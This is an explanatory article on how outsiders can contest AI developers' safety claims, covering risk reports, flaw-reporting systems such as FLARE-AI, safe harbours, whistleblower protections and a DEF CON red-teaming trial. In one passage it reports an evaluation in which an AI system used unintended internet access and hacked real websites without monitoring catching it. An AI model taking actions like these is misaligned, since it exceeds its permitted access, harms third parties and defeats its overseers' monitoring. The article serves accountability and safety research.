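# How outsiders can challenge AI safety claims: submitting evidence, raising formal objections and resolving disputes

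## Safety frameworks, safety claims and what a challenge process is

Companies that build advanced AI models publish statements about how safe those models are. A company might state that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that its filters stop people from using the model to break into computers. A challenge process is a set of rules by which people outside the company can contest such a statement. The rules set out where outsiders send their evidence, who has to read it, who decides if the company disagrees, and what changes if the outsiders are right. Software security and scientific publishing have run such processes for decades, but AI has only parts of one.

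### Where companies make their claims

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which thresholds matter and what it will do when a model crosses one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of developers committed to defining thresholds for risks they judged intolerable and specifying in advance what would follow if a model approached or crossed one, as Samadi recounts in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (2026). The current version of Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026.

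Some thresholds are much easier to test than others. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says a model reaches the tier for cyberattacks once it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Anyone with the model and a set of such problems could test this. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to check. The company considers it met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. Outsiders can't check either condition just by chatting with the model. Anthropic itself wrote in February 2026 that ruling out an earlier threshold of this sort took assessments "more subjective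 than we would like".

A *system card* (also called a model card) comes out with a model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. A recent one, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two names for the same model. Fable has the stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. The card for the next version, 5.2, followed on November 9.

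A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a developer makes a case for how large the risks from its models are. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers biological and chemical weapons, automated research, and misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its makers would reject). The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

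A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's framework calls for one when a model reaches what the company terms a Critical Capability Level, according to Samadi. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report comes close to being one, since it breaks its conclusion down into eight numbered claims. A long blog commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out the arithmetic behind them. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kind it knows about, the unknown kind that would show up across many situations, and the unknown kind that would show up only in particular contexts. For each it considers three quantities, so that

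total risk = sum of (*p* × *h* × *u*)

where *p* is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that countermeasures fail to stop. Anthropic does not put exact numbers on everything here, and thezvi doubts that anyone could. But the layout gives a critic something to aim at. If the countermeasures against one kind turned out to miss half the harm when the company had assumed a tenth, that part of the risk would be five times as large. The claims also lean on one another. Anthropic concedes, thezvi notes, that many of them would fail if Claim 1 were false, the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

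### Claims about models, safeguards and conduct

In these documents, a *safety claim* is a statement that a model or a company's practice meets a stated safety condition. The subject of the claim determines what counts as evidence against it.

Some safety claims are about what a model can do. In the September card, for example, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The natural way to contest the second part is to get the model to supply that expertise. One convincing success outweighs many failures, because a failure may only mean that the testers prompted the model poorly. But the challenger needs a version of the model without the strict safeguards, and a really persuasive demonstration would itself be dangerous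 to carry out or share.

Disputes about a model can also depend on exactly what the company has claimed. In the 5.2 card, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold for automated research. The next day it told investors in a filing that it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the card concerned one model and the filing rested on the models and the rate of progress that the company expects. An outsider who cited the filing to prove the card wrong would have lost, because the two documents made different claims. The underlying question was still open, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models in use in July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

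Claims about safeguards are usually easier to contest, because the evidence against a safeguard is a technique that defeats it, and whoever receives the technique can test it. In the September card, Anthropic wrote that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's sentence covers only what it had found, so it would still be true if a jailbreak turned up a week later. But the jailbreak would undermine the decision that relied on the safeguards, so it is better to challenge that decision. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as the reason Anthropic can offer the model to all users.

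Other claims are about conduct, such as "we followed our framework". To challenge one, an outsider needs dates and records, and may not need access to the model. Anyone can check some of these claims, such as whether a risk report came out within six months of the last one, but many can't be checked so easily. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company judged the risk from these lapses minimal. The testing lapse matters more than the delay, and an outsider would have had trouble finding it without seeing how the tests were run. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so some conduct claims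 are also a legal matter.

### Why outsiders, and why some people would rather not

The developer writes the claim, holds the evidence and gains from the release. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft the risk report. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Even a reviewer with unusually deep access may be unable to show readers what it saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that third parties are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

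None of this requires anyone to be dishonest, because people who have spent months on a system stop noticing certain things. For example, part of Anthropic's case is that its monitoring would catch a model that was behaving badly. In reply, thezvi cites an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a reason to ask for better evidence that the monitoring would work in the cases Anthropic cares about most, though it doesn't prove that the monitoring would fail in them.

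One objection to open challenge is that it would be slow, leak sensitive details and attract many bad submissions. The concern about leaks seems best supported by the evidence. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more scrutiny than there is now, accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A full public defence of a claim about biological weapons could show readers how to get past the safeguards.

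Speed is a problem too. Ten weeks separate the 5.1 card from the 5.2 card, so a dispute over Mythos 5.1 that took three months would have ended after its successor was on sale. Still, companies carry a good deal over from one model to the next. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and a flaw in those would have outlived the model in which somebody first found it. (A *flaw*, here, is model behaviour that violates the stated intent or limits of the system, whether or not it is a security weakness.)

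A bad objection can take minutes to write and days to answer. Honest critics make mistakes too. For example, thezvi apologises in advance for any errors in interpreting the 186-page August report. These problems are a reason to sort submissions with some care, but they would justify refusing all submissions only if good ones were very rare or worth very little.

### The stages of a challenge

Suppose a developer states that its filters block requests for help with a certain kind of cyberattack, and a student finds a wording that gets through. The process starts with the *published claim*, which has to be precise enough for both sides to tell what evidence would count against it. The student, called the *challenger*, then makes a *submission* containing the wording, the model's output, the version and the date. That submission is a *challenge*, an argument, with evidence, that a safety claim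 is false, unsupported or not being followed.

The next step is *triage*, the first sorting of submissions into those that get full review and those that do not. Somebody checks whether the wording still works and whether anyone has reported it before. They only have to look if the student has *standing*, the right to have one's challenge considered. The developer then gives a *response*, which might accept the finding or argue that the output is harmless and available in any textbook. If the rules oblige someone to answer or decide, the challenge is a *formal objection*. Otherwise the developer can leave the email unanswered.

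If the two sides still disagree, someone has to make a *decision*. The person or panel that does so is the *adjudicator*. Without one, the developer in effect rules on its own case. A successful challenge should lead to a *remedy*, which can range from repairing a filter or correcting a system card to withdrawing the model. The last stage is a *public record* of the challenge and its outcome, so that anyone who later reads the original claim can find both.

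### Two older models

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual practice for handling security flaws in software. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, who confirms it, then writes and releases a fix. One or both of them then publish the details on an agreed or announced schedule. Publishing before the fix would reveal the flaw to attackers while every user was still exposed. The prospect of publication gives the finder leverage, because a maker who ignores the report knows that the details may come out anyway. If the two cannot agree or the maker never replies, a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States can step in. Public catalogues then list the flaw under its own number. This process suits challenges to claims about safeguards, where the maker can reproduce the evidence and often repair the problem, but it is less suited to disputed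 estimates of risk, where there may be nothing to patch.

In peer review, a journal editor sends an author's manuscript to a few experts in the field, who report on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The author revises or rebuts, and the editor decides whether to publish. After publication, criticism can continue through letters, online comments and attempts to repeat the work, and the journal may correct or retract the paper. Because peer review examines arguments, it is a closer fit for a risk report or a safety case, where the likely failure is a weak step in the reasoning. An important difference is that a journal editor can reject a paper, while an AI developer publishes its own risk report and sells its product whether or not the reviewers were persuaded.

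### What developers invite today

Anthropic's policy provides for invited review, but its provisions on risk reports, external review and governance give members of the public no route for contesting a claim. The company selects outside experts with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board. It shows them a fuller version of the risk report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on any key claims they dispute. Anthropic must do this only when the trust requests it, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. In practice it has gone further. It published an outside review by METR alongside Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and its chief executive, Amodei, writes in *We Must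 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's.

The closest thing to a full challenge process in the policy is its internal reporting procedure, which has no equivalent for outsiders. Employees can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they like. The company must then investigate promptly, correct any problems it finds, document the outcome and update the board every quarter.

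Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a public bug bounty on the company's safeguards, which pays "anyone" who finds jailbreak techniques of concern. Hundreds of people have taken part. The company ran bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April 20 and September 11, 2026, and used them as the benchmark for an automated system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined.

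OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, also keeps the decision inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI (2026) has since added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws. Samadi notes that this newer framework provides for external experts to participate.

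Informal criticism sometimes works. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, readers noticed that its wording on AI "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic rewrote the passage in April to make clear that it meant capabilities. This was an easy correction, and Anthropic said it did not significantly change the policy. Harder objections may not get an answer. In Claim 6 of the August report, Anthropic argues that it would be somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that it did not know about. Against this, thezvi argues that if misalignment that widespread has gone undetected, people have probably not mitigated it either. Anthropic may well have a good reply, but its policy does not require it to give one.

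## Who may submit a challenge, and how they are protected

AI companies seldom write rules about who may submit a challenge. In practice, that depends on whether a company has a contact address for the kind of problem someone has found, and whether that person can bear the risk of using it.

### What different challengers see

Ordinary users see how a model behaves on real tasks, often in settings its developer never tested. They notice when a chatbot encourages a delusion or gives out someone's personal details, but they can't tell how often this happens to others or whether the company already knows. Anthropic lists an email address where users can report safety issues and jailbreaks. Users mainly risk losing their account, which matters a good deal to someone who has built a business on it.

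Some of the people a model harms never use it. If someone turns a woman's photograph into a fake nude image, she may see the image but not know which model made it. A patient may never learn that software misread their scan. To complain, these people may have to hand over images or medical records that they want to keep private.

Independent researchers can test a safeguard by wording the same request many ways and counting the failures, but this looks much like an attack. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre said researchers fear losing their accounts, which has happened at several companies, and hurting their chances of a job at one. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers an early review of seven leading developers, none of which fully protected outside researchers.

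Competitors know how AI systems fail and have the resources to test them at scale. A flaw in one company's model often exists in another's too, so a rival may find it in its own model first. But reporting the flaw could mean admitting to the same weakness, and others would suspect the rival's motive. That motive matters little if the recipient can reproduce the result, but it matters more if the challenge rests on the rival's judgement.

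Of the people who might submit a challenge, employees have the best access to evidence. Those who ran the weak tests that Anthropic reported in its 2024 review, for example, could have known about the problem the day they ran them. Employees also take the greatest risk, because they could lose their jobs and have often signed confidentiality agreements.

### Channels for some problems and not others

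Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%), and only 48 companies explicitly mentioned flaws related to AI. Attacks that resemble ordinary hacking were usually in scope. Model extraction, in which someone reconstructs a private model through its public interface, was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations. Companies that build models tended to have clearer policies than those that only build products on them. Most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned harmful content, which many policies leave out.

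This is awkward for anyone who wants to use a jailbreak to contest a claim about safeguards. Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes for others, and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from it. It asks people to email those to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate the problem. The student can therefore report her jailbreak, but an email address gives her no way to stay anonymous while following what happens to her report.

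Only some paid testing is open to everyone. Anyone could enter the safeguards bounty that Anthropic ran in 2026, but under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, people apply, wait for an invitation and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI vets outside testers for its own network and commissions their work, according to a January 2026 CyberScoop news report, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some of these testers do as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate OpenAI programme on safety and misuse.

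### Three proposals from 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a better system would need. Its 34 authors came from universities, security firms, nonprofits and a few AI developers, and some had already tried coordinated reporting at the hacker conference DEF CON.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose that everyone use a standard flaw report. It would identify the system and the time, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies that the behaviour violates. Rules of engagement would accompany the report. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists the main ones, which come from security research: doing no harm to users, protecting their privacy and reporting responsibly.

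They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A researcher could report a flaw anonymously and still talk to the company while it reproduced and fixed the problem. The company would offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith under stated rules. Under Longpre and Appel's wording, the company commits not to take legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke the rules, so researchers don't have to prove their innocence.

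The most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone it affects, which could include the developer, its data suppliers, companies hosting the model, makers of apps built on it and government agencies. The public would find out later. The center would set the length of the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

### FLARE-AI

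Members of the same group then built a working version of the report and part of the routing. Their open-source website, FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Four belong to developers (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI). Most of the others belong to security bodies, such as the CERT Coordination Center, or to AI incident databases. The OECD's is a framework that some governments use internally, and the public can't submit anything through it.

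The 12 reporting systems vary widely. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while the one from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Nine systems have a way to make reports public, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. Only CERT's form, the AI Incident Database and Anthropic's form on HackerOne allow anonymity. Anthropic's form arguably doesn't count for safety challenges, because the company excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses" from that programme and redirects jailbreaks to email.

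Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted detail. Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and is available through many products, so an engineer trying to reproduce a problem has to know which version and product the reporter used. Security researchers tested the prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. In response to the consultations, the team also changed the label "Policy violations" to "Potential policy violations", because the original could be read as a confession by the reporter.

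The form now has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine the type of report. For example, if the flaw hasn't harmed anyone yet but an attacker could exploit it, the answers lead to a vulnerability report.

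In the second step, reporters identify the affected system and can give their contact details if they wish. A reporter who doesn't know the system can choose "unknown", which helps people like the woman with the faked photograph. Reporters pick the kind of harm before they describe the flaw in detail. They rate the flaw's severity for individuals and for society separately, since a chatbot's flattery might do little damage to any one user but a great deal across millions. Other fields are for the steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting files, the policies it may breach and any plans to publish. Only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. In the eighth step, the reporter downloads the finished report and chooses who should get it.

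Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on models from four companies currently has to fill in four forms, and there is little evidence that developers pass such reports to one another. The FLARE-AI site produces a single file that the recipients' software can read, then preselects recipients based on what the reporter has entered. It adds the developer of any model the reporter names, CERT if the flaw is a security vulnerability, and the incident databases if harm has already occurred. The reporter makes the final choice of recipients. By default the site keeps no copy of the report, so an attacker can't break into it and steal a collection of unrepaired flaws.

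Material that is illegal to possess needs different treatment. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher may commit a crime just by keeping the output as evidence or sending it to the developer. Among the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance about this. Reporters who answer yes to the third question on FLARE-AI can't continue with the ordinary form and are directed to the appropriate authorities instead. Some child-safety experts had suggested also letting the reporter file a note that named the model and the type of risk, without the material, but Longpre and colleagues chose to block these reports entirely. That is safer for the reporter, but the developer won't learn of this serious risk through FLARE-AI.

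The site opened on July 1, 2026 as a demonstration. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations so far. They did not name a developer among them, although several developers had helped with the design. One connection is to VINCE, where CERT coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities. Experts there review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue. This arrangement is the closest yet to the proposed coordination centre. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would go further and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set reporting standards and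 keep a central database of AI flaws, according to Knight (2026) in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*.

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research. It is better suited to reporting a jailbreak, where the reporter could cite the developer's safety framework among the policies breached, than to disputing the reasoning in a risk report. Most of the fields don't apply to an objection like thezvi's to Claim 6.

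### How far anonymity goes

Anonymity makes it harder to punish someone for reporting a flaw, but also harder to ask them for any missing details an engineer needs to reproduce it. FLARE-AI therefore makes contact details optional and explains why they help.

Submitting a report anonymously doesn't hide the account that ran the test. A useful report includes the exact wording and time of the conversation, and FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier so that the developer can find the conversation in its logs. Anyone who can find the conversation can probably find the account. Leaving these details out hides the researcher better but weakens her report, so a promise about what the company will do once it knows who she is may be more useful to her than an anonymous form.

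### What a safe harbour promises

Computer misuse laws often apply only to people who acted without permission. A safe harbour gives researchers permission in advance. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. It applies to probing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safeguards, which many older promises to security researchers did not clearly cover.

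Adoption is voluntary. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, by default for new programmes, but a company has to select the AI version, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. Selecting it doesn't widen the programme's scope, so a company could adopt it and still decline to consider jailbreaks.

Protection also depends on who decides what counts as good faith. HackerOne lists conduct that may not qualify, such as withholding findings until someone pays or copying a model to build a competing product. In less clear cases, it advises that the company should not decide alone. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to established practice, and the company cannot withdraw protection afterwards. In its own bounty programme, by contrast, Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher acted in good faith, though it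 generally presumes good faith if the person follows the policy. In a dispute over a finding that damaged one of its safety claims, Anthropic would therefore also judge the challenger's conduct.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. That is reasonable, but it does little to reassure researchers who worry that nobody knows how the law applies to jailbreaks.

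A company can give permission only for its own systems. In the safe harbour for its bug bounty, GitHub warns researchers that it "cannot bind any third party". People often use AI models through another company's product, so a researcher who tests Claude inside a coding tool may need permission from both Anthropic and the toolmaker.

Protection from account bans is also incomplete. An exemption from the terms of service may remove the grounds for a ban, but HackerOne does not list keeping or restoring accounts among the commitments. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. That figure covers every kind of violation, and the number of researchers affected is unknown. With so many bans, a promise of good treatment is unlikely to help much unless researchers can register an account before testing or get a quick appeal afterwards.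 *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the implied threat of a ban as itself a deterrent.

Outside testers can also face legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute on computer misuse. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias may not be looking for a security flaw. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

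Copyright law raises a similar problem, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office has granted limited exemptions for security research. According to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, HackerOne has also supported an exemption for good-faith AI research. An AI company can waive its own rights under these laws, but not anyone else's.

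### Protection for employees

A safe harbour for outsiders does not protect an engineer who learns at work that a published claim is false. The engineer's first option is usually to report it internally, which Anthropic lets its staff do anonymously. This is quick and keeps secrets inside the company, but the investigators answer to the same leadership that approved the claim.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI developers' employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the statute's transparency rules or that its activities pose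 a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

The transparency ground is more useful for contesting safety claims. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. An employee with records of a skipped test therefore doesn't have to show that a catastrophe was likely. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

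The protection also excludes a salesperson who comes across the same records and a safety engineer who sends them to a journalist, although more general laws may help either of them. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

### Should anyone be able to submit a challenge?

The best reason to let anyone submit a challenge is that a reproducible flaw is real no matter who finds it. Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 websites were using the plugin. A rule that admitted only people with credentials would have excluded him.

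The best reason for restricting who may submit a challenge is that reviewers have limited time, and the tools that helped Otto also help people submit worthless reports. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, reports that machine-written submissions are overloading security teams and breaking bounty programmes, and that they hid a serious flaw at Apple. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that a flood of minor reports is one of the main difficulties for schemes like FLARE-AI.

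Companies have good reason to vet people who need special access, such as access to a model without its biological safeguards. But this access often comes with a duty of confidentiality, so the people best placed to discover that a claim is false may be less free than others to report it. If only vetted testers could submit challenges, the public might never hear of their objections.

The argument for letting anyone submit is strong for flaws that a recipient can check quickly. If a flood of submissions arrives, the recipient should demand better evidence, or perhaps use reputation scores or deposits, before screening people by who they are. An objection to the reasoning in a risk report takes much longer to answer, so the right to a full written answer might sensibly be narrower than the right to submit. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction by giving companies that build on a general-purpose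 model a specific right to complain about its provider. But if AI developers chose who held such a right, they could leave out their most persistent critics.

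## What a challenge has to show

A challenger has to show that a developer's claim is wrong, which is possible only if the claim is definite. Suppose a student gets a request for help with a cyberattack past a filter. If the developer wrote that the filter blocks every such request, her one example disproves the claim. If it wrote that the filter blocks 99% of them, her example may be one of the failures it already admitted to, and she still has to show that the filter misses more than 1%. If it wrote only that the model does well on safety tests, nothing she finds can contradict it.

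### Claims that nobody can contradict

Claims of the last kind are common. In *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) write that language models "cannot be flawed", because their makers publish properties such as test scores without stating what the models are for. They ask whether WildGuard, a safety filter from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), could replace human moderators on English-language social networks in South Africa. A score on a general test of toxic language doesn't show whether it could. If someone used the filter this way and it did badly, Ai2 could fairly reply that it had never recommended the filter for that job.

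Software security reports need less detail because the field has a general definition of a vulnerability, roughly a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that no such definition covers a model's mistakes. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use to its maker. Whether an output is a flaw at all depends on what the developer meant to build. The French company Mistral released a bare model for others to adapt and build into larger systems, so a rude answer from it doesn't contradict anything Mistral promised. The same answer would be a flaw in a chatbot that its maker calls safe for children.

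Cattell and colleagues therefore judge a flaw against the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. *Intent* is what the system is for and how well its maker expects it to work. *Scope* is the limits of its intended operation, including the problems its maker already knows about. Their sample statements of intent differ a good deal in how testable they are. In one, the maker of an imaginary image generator promises pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. In another, the maker of an imaginary malware detector promises a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 on each customer's accumulated data, provided the customer has more than 100 devices. A critic can check the malware detector's error rates on the data of any customer the promise covers, but would have to argue for a definition of bias before testing the image generator for it.

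The claims in a safety case also need to be specific enough to test. Developers start from broad claims and break them down into smaller ones that they can test, according to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). An outsider can challenge a figure for how long a skilled attacker needs to find a jailbreak more easily than a statement that safeguards keep the risk of misuse low.

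For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, to include behaviour that violates an "implicit" policy. This covers the woman with the faked photograph, who shouldn't have to find a developer's written promise that its model would not undress people in photographs. But a developer can always deny that it had an implicit policy. The broader definition seems better for reporting harm, and the narrower one for proving that a published claim is false.

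### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues built a procedure called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure around the narrow definition. It starts with an extended model card, in which the vendor (the company that makes or sells the system) describes the complete system, including its filters. The vendor writes a mission statement, gives as many precise measures of performance as it can, and lists what is out of scope, mainly known problems that it can't or won't fix within the next year. For example, it might write that its model has no protections and that prompt injections (instructions an attacker hides in text that the model reads) are out of scope.

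The card has to cover the complete system because a language model may be able to produce hate speech that a separate filter stops the user from seeing. A challenger who got hate speech out of the model without the filter would not have disproved the vendor's claim, because the vendor never denied that the model alone could produce it.

Anyone who thinks the system violates its card can submit a report. The report contains at least one sample input, the output that the model should not have produced, and an argument that together they contradict the card. The reporter also states whether the problem looks one-off or systematic.

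The vendor reviews the report first and rejects it on technical grounds if the samples don't show what the reporter claims. If they do, the vendor checks whether the behaviour is in scope and whether it violates the intent. The student's report would fail here if the card excluded jailbreaks. Even if a report passes both checks, the vendor can reject it on statistical grounds or ask for more data if there are too few samples or the reporter picked them in a biased way.

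The statistical ground is the easiest to abuse. A challenger can present a few unlucky failures as typical, and a vendor can dismiss a sound report by claiming that the system is working within its normal error rate, which often nobody else can check. Cattell and colleagues would therefore let a submitter appeal any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. If the vendor argues that a fair sample would show no violation, the panel can ask for the data behind that argument. Some of the data may be too sensitive for the submitter to see, in which case the panel and the vendor decide together how to handle them. If the data refute the report, the dispute ends without a public fight. If they don't, the panel can recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection, and the vendor has to start fixing it.

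There are precedents for this. MITRE handles disputes over entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the bounty companies Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer appeals or mediation. Cattell and colleagues expect reporters and vendors to settle the vast majority of cases themselves, as they do in software, so the panel should have little work.

The panel would sometimes have to interpret a vendor's promises. For example, a vendor might promise that its pictures of people in various professions match the demographics of the United States. No finite set of pictures will match exactly. On a strict reading, any deviation violates the card unless the vendor allowed for a margin, but the panel might decline to recognise a violation if the deviation is within industry standards. Promises can also conflict if a vendor promises both to treat political groups alike and to enforce a rule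 against abuse, and one group breaks the rule far more often.

Users will also use a general-purpose model in ways the vendor never listed. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it. They leave the threshold open, as either a percentage of users or a number of deployments, and suggest a review every three or six months. For a report about an unlisted use, the panel would decide whether the use is common, assess how severe and widespread the harm is, and ask the vendor about technical constraints. It could then admit the report, suggest a change to the next card, advise on a stopgap, or decide that the public should know about the problem even though it is out of scope.

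Without such a clause, a vendor does best by writing as little as possible, since a sparse card is hard to violate. The clause removes part of that advantage, but because it only extends the list of uses, a vendor could still describe performance too vaguely for anyone to measure a shortfall.

After accepting a report, the vendor keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions, because a fixed flaw can come back.

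### The trial at DEF CON

In August 2024 the AI Village, the group that runs the AI events at DEF CON, tried the procedure on a real model at an event called Generative Red Team 2. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the event. The target was OLMo, Ai2's open language model, with WildGuard as its filter. The organisers had three months to prepare and relied on four pieces of existing software. They made deliberately lofty claims in the model card for the event, and on August 9 they told a packed room that the hackers would fail to find flaws.

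Over the next two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives a slightly different total of $7,850, paid to 48 people, so most participants won nothing.

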